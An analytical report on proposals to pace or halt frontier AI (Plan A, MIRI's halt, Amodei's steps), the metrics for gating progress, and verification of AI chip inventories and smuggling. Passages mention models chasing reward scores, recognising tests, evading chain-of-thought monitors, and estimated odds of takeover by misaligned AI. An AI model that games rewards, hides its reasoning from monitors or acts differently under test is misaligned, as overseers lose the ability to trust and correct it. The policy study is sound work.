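James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that 50% growth in one year was realistic. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, guesses 30% to 60% a year and predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A cap per person would help the United States, while one based on current robot numbers would help China. Nobody has a good way to compare robots, whereas chips have a known speed. The ceiling on AI capability could stay in place without the robot cap, and the reviewer suggests negotiating the cap a year or two later. Slower growth would be a bigger political problem, because it would leave less money to share with people who lost their jobs and countries that gave up a chance to lead.

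### Starting at home

In the scenario, the international deal comes before serious regulation in the United States. Since July the authors have become less attached to that order. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American methods and train their models on the outputs of American ones.

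Hamamoto describes several tentative ways to do this that the AI Futures Project published in August. The government could order a temporary pause, or let companies automate AI research only with older models, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. It could also bar any system that outside assessors judged too risky. Or it could make companies reserve compute for other purposes, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that others can inspect, which would leave 5% for everything else.

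Kokotajlo proposed a less strict limit when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. He cited estimates that the leading companies use about half their compute for AI research and suggested reducing that to about 10%. If the authors' estimate for a tenfold cut also holds for smaller ones, this fivefold cut would make the final acceleration three or four times slower. That is a substantial delay for a measure that doesn't require China's agreement, though it would still require inspectors who could distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

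### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to start domestically, but his plan is much looser. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, but he now argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

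Amodei's first step is to put outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with much the same access as employees. They would come from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could read the company's plans and question its engineers, so they would not have to rely on the company's own account of how it trained a model, as evaluators who see only the finished model must.

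Anthropic has committed to this step unilaterally. Amodei also asks governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Sam Altman said within hours that OpenAI would do the same, according to Hamamoto.

The other two steps are requests, because Anthropic can't carry them out alone. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, and Amodei says it would need government support. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking into account how hard it is to check compliance. He does not insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

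Anthropic's promise to let outsiders watch it does not commit it to slowing down. The promise matters because any later agreement on speed would need people who could notice a breach. The limits on speed come in the second step and depend on competitors and governments.

Plan A also differs from Amodei on who should be ahead. Amodei hopes that coordinated pacing could give alignment work an extra year or two while the United States keeps its lead. Under Plan A, the leaders publish their methods and wait while others catch up. This would be hard for an American company to accept, but it gives China a clearer reason to sign.

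| | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Amodei's three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unapproved training above 10²² FLOP, and research into better training methods | All new training in 2029; after that, training above the current ceiling and secret frontier research | No ban on training; agreed limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
| Duration | No end date; perhaps decades | 2029 to 2040, or longer if alignment is unsolved | Perhaps an extra year or two before critical capability levels |
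| Members | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | The United States and China first, then all countries with major AI programmes or part of the chip supply chain | Anthropic alone for the first step; companies in democracies for the second; authoritarian governments for the third |
| Checks | Where chips are, whether anyone is training on them, and whether anyone is doing banned research | Where chips are, what they are running, all frontier research, and the safety of more capable models | Safety practices inside companies, then compliance by other companies and countries |

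### An advance that still ends in superintelligence

Some critics think Plan A only delays the disaster. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that letting the research continue under complicated regulations would not reduce the risk of extinction much. This reader wanted to ban new models altogether and punish researchers for sharing new knowledge, the opposite of total research transparency. The reader feared that somebody would publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controlling the big data centres would then no longer help.

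One author replied that a ban on sharing ideas would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the companies' safety cases. The author was open to a harsher plan if there was political will for it and a way to reduce the harm. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not keep a deal stable either, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

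Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a different worry. He thinks people who work on alignment with AI's help will probably settle on wrong answers. The right answer may be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he doubts that people who had come so far would accept it. Still, he does not regard attempting Plan A as completely fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

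Plan A does not deny that it leads to superintelligence, but argues that a halt would probably collapse and lead there too, and that researchers who had spent the halt studying weaker models would know less about alignment when the race resumed. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A, compared with 25% in a race at nearly full speed. Hamamoto reports these figures and says Lifland has little confidence in their exact values. They leave a 28% chance of a takeover even under the plan he recommends. Kokotajlo likens Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone and says that the alternatives are worse.

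Lifland's figures compare Plan A with a race, but these critics are proposing a halt. Compared with a halt, the case for Plan A depends largely on the 2035 pause. By then, researchers would have much better models to study and far more help. But Plan A's own default forecast puts superintelligence only two months away from that point, so governments would have very little time to react if the deal broke down. A halt that began now would stop development further from superintelligence, which would give researchers less to learn from but governments more time to respond if it failed.

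## How each step would be measured and who would allow the next

The governments running Plan A would need a way to measure each step and a rule for allowing the next. Ideally, the measure would be available before a model is trained and would also track how dangerous the model is. Most available measures do only one of these.

### Training compute

Compute is the easiest measure to check. A developer can calculate a run's FLOP before starting, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips used and how long they run, without understanding the model.

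Training compute used to be a fair guide to a model's capability. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took up 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced better models, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on other methods. In distillation, they train a small model on a larger one's outputs, so the small model gains abilities from computation that isn't included in its own FLOP count. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that governments were writing laws around pretraining just as companies were turning to alternatives.

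By December 2026, training compute had become a much less reliable guide to which models were at the frontier. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so this tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

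This is a smaller problem for a halt than for a phased entry. MIRI's upper limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, far enough below the frontier that a rough measure may be enough. A phased entry needs a limit close to the frontier, where two training runs of the same size can produce very different models.

### Capability tests

Testing the finished model measures its abilities more directly. A single test stops being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates its own version. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on it, and that an unreleased model from November scores 186.3.

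The seven-point difference is hard to interpret. The index ranks models, but a seven-point gain at 180 need not reflect the same improvement as one at 130, and nobody could infer from a ceiling of 190 what a model at 189 could do. The measured speed of progress can also depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The abilities that matter most here may be the hardest to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

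A bigger difficulty is predicting a model's capabilities before it is trained. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* notes that researchers can predict how pretraining performance improves with scale, but not how test scores improve. A developer trying to stay under a capability ceiling could therefore exceed it by accident.

Regulators could at least watch for a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of its pace within two to three months. But the AI Futures Project expects the last stretch of a race to take only about two months, so regulators might notice too late.

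### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, before any RL. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the ones that appeared probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 0.69 for 2.

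*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity puts general ability into one number, doesn't saturate as tests do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. The paper also gives OpenAI's figures, measured on part of its codebase that it had kept out of training. They fall from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased one. If these are natural logarithms, the unreleased model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between about 2.1 equally likely tokens, compared with about 2.5 for GPT-4o.

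Small changes in perplexity can accompany enormous changes in ability, and nobody knows how to translate one into the other. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale.

### OpenAI's common limits

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone (passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes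 out before it answers (its chain of thought).

OpenAI could soon reach the range Pachocki describes. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.732 to Pachocki's range would take two and a half to four months at the newer rate and at least a year and a half at the older one. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the recent drop is mostly OpenAI catching up, because it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, progress may slow again.

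A week after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put forward a broader version of the proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

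This looks a lot like Plan A's rising ceiling, except that companies would set it. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki's post doesn't specify who would judge whether a company had reached a milestone. Without an outside judge, each company would decide for itself when to continue.

### Anthropic's reply

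Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the disclosure and publishing Anthropic's own curve. The loss on that curve fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for the strongest model Anthropic uses internally.

These numbers don't mean that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which Davidmanheim notes makes its models look better. If a model gives a single-token word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. Splitting the word into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, lowers the perplexity to 2, although the model predicts the word no better. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party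 could easily make a shared dataset for testing every company's models.

Kaplan's main objection is harder to fix. Perplexity misses whatever a model learns during RL, and since 2024 that has been a great deal. He compared OpenAI's published figures with the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, and 凤凰网 gives the results:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
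| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines the same problem in models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues think RL alone might be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

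Kaplan also thinks perplexity is too easy to game. A developer could change the last part of pretraining, or the objective, to make a model's perplexity look worse without hurting its final abilities. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler version. Kaplan argues that capability scores are harder to fake because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests. This is a good argument for released models, but outsiders would have little chance of catching a lie about an internal model unless they had evaluators inside the company.

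Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more RL, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence that stronger pretraining helps, he compares four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test. Showing that the cap would backfire would instead require comparing equally capable models, some of which owed more to pretraining and others more to RL.

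*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects contrary results, in which models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, leaving less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people still oversee it.

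Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a simple perplexity limit, if a reasonable third party enforced it, because companies could improve the standard later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force and could apply them all at once when it was lifted.

### Estimated risk

A safety case is the only one of these measures that addresses danger directly. It can account for the same model being riskier in a badly guarded data centre, or safer under a new monitoring method. It also depends the most on judgement. Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a perplexity limit, because the limit at least involves a concrete number.

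Informed people also give very different estimates of the risk. Eli Lifland's figures imply a 28% chance of an AI takeover under Plan A, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. A rule that the risk must be below 1% would do little to resolve their disagreement.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. Governments could reject the council's judgement because they were more or less cautious, or cared more about unemployment. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers had solved a list of problems modelled on the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Experts would find it easier to agree that a proof was correct than that a risk was below 1%. But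 somebody would have to choose problems whose solutions would make AI safe, and AI might solve them quickly. AI has since solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the original Millennium problems.

It would be sensible for technical evaluators to report the measurements and for governments to decide whether to allow the next step, because that decision involves how much risk to accept and for what benefit, which measurement can't settle.

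### What would end an agreement

Finke distinguishes conditions that relax an agreement from those that end it. The paper's example is an agreement between NATO's members and China to cap training compute, with the cap rising whenever a condition is met. Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. Their provisions for ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

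The right condition for ending the restrictions depends on what the agreement is for. If the aim is never to build some kinds of AI, the agreement doesn't need a condition for ending. The parties could still end it by unanimous consent under international law, but they might keep it long after the danger had passed. If the aim is to gain time, the parties can set a fixed term and vote on an extension. A fixed term has a clear end, but developers who expect the vote to fail can spend the last year preparing for a burst of training. If the aim is to make AI safe, the restrictions should last until experts are satisfied that it is, which could take a very long time.

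Governments could sign the same agreement for different reasons. A breakthrough in alignment would satisfy a country that feared losing control of AI, but not one that had signed to protect jobs. The two countries would then disagree about whether to relax the limits, even if they agreed on every measurement.

A country will also want a way out if others overtake it. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. That would let a member leave in time to respond to an outsider that had just acquired enough chips to catch up. MIRI's agreement requires a year's notice. A longer notice period gives the remaining members more time to react, but makes joining less attractive.

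Finke ranks accuracy first, meaning that the condition should track the real risk. National sovereignty comes next, followed by how easy the condition is to verify and whether earlier treaties have used it. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A fixed period would let countries sign before agreeing on a test for safety, and the experts would know more by the time they had to write one. It would also postpone the hardest negotiation until the companies were impatient to restart.

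### When to pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching it now gives people more expected years of life than never launching it when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%.

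Those cut-offs compare launching now with never launching. Someone who can wait has to compare the fall in AI risk with the share of people who die in the meantime. Bostrom's 40 years implies that about 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a fifth each year, the first year of waiting removes ten percentage points of risk, far more than the 2.5% who die. After seven years the risk is about 10%, and another year would remove only two points, so it is better to launch. In Bostrom's own results the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

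The best delay also depends on other assumptions. It is longer if people care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life then count for less, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better. Medical progress during the pause would also justify a longer delay, because fewer people would die waiting. In the example above, if expert-level AI halved the death rate while superintelligence stayed banned, the best delay would rise from seven years to ten.

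The biggest assumption is that only people alive now count. Bostrom made this assumption deliberately and left future generations for later work. His earlier research found that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who wants a halt lasting decades can therefore accept all of his arithmetic and still reject his conclusion.

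For many settings of the model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. That makes sense if safety research goes much faster once researchers can study the real system.

Amodei makes a similar argument about pausing now. He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He says studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In Bostrom's terms, he believes safety research would have been too slow in 2023 to justify waiting but is now fast enough.

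He is probably right about research on the models themselves. GPT-4 could not have broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, so nobody could have used it to study how that happens. But governments could have used a pause in 2023 to count chips and develop ways to inspect data centres, neither of which required better models.

Amodei's argument could also justify putting off a pause forever, since researchers will always be able to learn more from next year's models than from this year's. The best reply is that models may be getting harder to study. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable and models to become more aware of being tested. That favours pausing while models are capable enough to have serious problems but people can still read much of their reasoning, which may mean pausing soon.

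It also matters whether the pause comes before or after training. A finished model gives researchers something to study, but thieves can steal it, and its developer can use it to speed up AI research without releasing it. A pause that only delayed public deployment would not prevent either. Anthropic has started to pause briefly at both points. On 30 November, according to Landymore, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

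## Finding and counting the chips

Governments can enforce a limit on AI training only if they know where the chips are. People can copy code and ideas across a border unnoticed, but somebody has to make, sell, house and power every chip. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors concentrate on chips rather than on data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI.

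Very few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors would also have to visit China's own chip designers and factories, such as Huawei and SMIC. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complicated to build in secret today, and probably for some years to come.

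They divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping people from using known chips to break the rules, sending every new chip to a monitored site, and finding undeclared existing chips. They compare eight proposals and find that most of the detail concerns chips inspectors already know about.

### Taking an inventory

An inventory would start with the chip factories' production records. Since every frontier AI chip needs special memory and packaging, inspectors could check a factory's figures against its suppliers' sales. They would then use chip sales records to identify the buyers, and the owners would have to declare how many chips they had and where.

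Suppose factory records show that a million chips have shipped. Owners declare 960,000 and can prove that another 25,000 have broken. Inspectors then have to look for the remaining 15,000, or 1.5% of the total.

Researchers have already traced most frontier AI chips to their owners without any power to demand records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. They think more work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. A survey of the largest data centres located only 15% of the chips, though it did not look for smaller sites.

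Next, inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that no chips are removed. Seals would show whether anyone had opened the equipment between visits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin this immediately, because it requires permission to enter the data centres but no new technology.

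Chips could eventually be located remotely. Each chip would hold a secret digital key and use it to sign replies to servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server's request and the chip's reply take less than 10 milliseconds both ways, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Timing replies to several servers could narrow the chip's location to a region without anyone entering the building. But anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so Scher and Thiergart expect that chips will need better protection against tampering first.

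| Step | What inspectors learn | When it could start |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Now, if the manufacturers cooperate |
| Declarations | Where owners say their chips are | Now |
| Visits, seals and cameras | Whether the declared chips exist and stay where they are | Now, if governments allow access |
| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where each chip is | After more work on chip security |
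| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large undeclared sites are | Now, for sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Where smaller undeclared sites may be | Now, but nobody can predict the results |

Most of the other methods that Scher and Thiergart review need years of research and development. They still think countries could verify many agreements very soon, because inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, judging that countries could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

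The two reports differ partly because Harack and colleagues set themselves a harder task. They want to check what the chips compute, even in data centres that armies and intelligence agencies use, without exposing secrets. Counting chips reveals much less, although a government may not want a rival to know even how many its army has. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible.

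### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten consider undeclared chips the hardest part of the problem, and smaller sites are harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs heavy cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. An automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container and uses about as much electricity as an ordinary mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

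These estimates assume the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to hide. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The difficulty of finding small clusters is a bigger problem for a halt than for a phased entry. Ten thousand H100s could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, and a hundred could do it in about four months. Satellites therefore can't enforce that limit on their own, and they can't find a cluster of 16 chips at all. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and people willing to talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and note strong precedent for them. But a small site employs few people, so fewer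 could report it.

Several small sites could also work together on one training run. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to hunting for secret data centres. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

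### How much compute a covert project might have

According to the case for Plan A, some chips would stay hidden, but too few to matter for a long time. The figures are confusing because they are fractions of different totals.

The AI Futures Project assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with about half of them doing AI research. In a branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000. Plan A also says that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. Thirty times 500,000 is 15 million, so the comparison seems to be with one leading laboratory, not all of them together.

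| | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| World total, start of 2029 | 200 million | 100% |
| All AI research | 100 million | 50% |
| One leading laboratory, as the 30-fold gap implies | 15 million | 7.5% |
| Untraced chips, if governments trace 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% |
| Untraced chips, if governments trace 99% | 2 million | 1% |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |

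*Introducing Plan A* gives the 98.5% figure, and other accounts of the plan give about 99%. With either figure, the untraced chips in the table outnumber the covert project's chips by at least four to one.

Part of the explanation may be that *Introducing Plan A* describes China hiding 1.5% of its own compute, not of the world's. If China had about 33 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of the world total, 1.5% would be about 500,000.

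The 98.5% may also be a deliberately cautious figure. Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. This 80% range equals 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The covert project's 500,000 is well inside it, and the 1.5% is just above it.

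One reader of the scenario asked why the covert project would need until about 2043 to match top experts, when the deal had stopped an open race only about a year short of superintelligence. The reply was that progress depends heavily on compute.

The authors estimate that a tenfold cut in research compute makes progress six times slower, which allows a rough check of this. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, the slowdown is the size of the cut raised to the power 0.78, so a thirtyfold cut makes progress about 14 times slower. A year of work would then take about 14 years and finish in 2043 or 2044, which matches the scenario. The authors' range for the tenfold cut is a slowdown of 3.5 to 8 times, so with a thirtyfold cut the same work could take anywhere from 6 to 22 years.

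The result also depends on how many chips the project has. The paper's median estimate was that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. That is only ten times fewer than 15 million, so the same year of work would take about six years instead of 14.

A slow covert project gives other countries more time to find it. If spies and inspectors had a 10% chance of discovering it each year, it would have a 53% chance of staying secret for six years and a 23% chance for 14. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that AI chips probably wear out after about five years. If so, a covert project would have to keep replacing them while inspectors were tracking every new chip.

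Plan A puts the overall chance that a covert project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. It gives the deal itself about a 50% chance of collapsing or becoming much weaker by then. Plan A also says that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects, and that more research could improve the estimates a lot.

### What smuggling suggests about the estimates

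The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this number by combining two methods. First, it added up the smuggling cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and got about 530,000. Second, it estimated the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000. Both methods involve a lot of guesswork, but their rough agreement is reassuring. The think tank CNAS (2025) had estimated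 about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Two cases make up most of Epoch AI's list. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a December 2026 indictment describes Megaspeed's alleged role in the Super Micro scheme. Epoch AI treated the cases as separate, so it may have counted some of the servers twice.

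The indictment also alleges that the smugglers deceived American inspectors after the chips had gone to China. An inspector who only counts boxes can evidently be wrong, so treaty inspectors would need to check that the chips work and match the factory's records.

Enforcement became more active in 2026. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over the sale of 130 of Nvidia's flagship servers. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), by December there were at least five American prosecutions, and the Commerce Department had said that shipments of advanced chips to five more countries would need licences, with some exceptions.

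An inventory that both countries had agreed to would be easier to enforce than these export controls. Selling the restricted chips inside China is legal, and their owners don't have to declare them to the United States. Under a treaty, China would have to declare the chips and let inspectors in.

Still, smugglers had brought more computing power into China by 2025 than Plan A's covert project would have in 2029. Those chips are scattered among many buyers and will be old by 2029. But if smugglers kept supplying 3% of a world total that grew to 200 million H100-equivalents, China would have 6 million smuggled H100-equivalents, 12 times as many as the covert project. Plan A's estimate is for an effort that starts one year before the deal, while a government willing to cheat might also fail to declare chips that private companies had been importing for years.

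This is a good reason to start tracking chips before there is a treaty. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Compute would have to double roughly every year to reach 200 million by the start of 2029, so more than three-quarters of the chips that would then exist have not been made yet. If governments began recording new chips in January 2027, they would know the first owner of nearly all of those.

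### Objections about time, trust and Taiwan

Critics doubt that governments could build all this quickly enough. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A calls for declarations and monitoring equipment to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years. But the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, accurate reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

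The delay would hamper the monitoring of computations more than the counting of chips. Until the better equipment is ready, inspectors can visit buildings and install ordinary cameras, and can have any chips they can't check switched off, as under MIRI's agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if governments could not track new chips, they could stop production at the few factories that make them. Switching off chips or stopping factories would be very expensive, so governments would probably do either only in an emergency or for a short time.

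Friedman also disputes that the plan is "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Each government would still have to trust the first declarations, the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and whoever settled disputes, and would have to believe that the other was not using inspections to spy. He is right that some trust would remain, but inspectors could check many of these things against one another. To hide a large number of chips, a government would need false declarations that agreed with the manufacturers' sales, the electricity records and what employees told interviewers.

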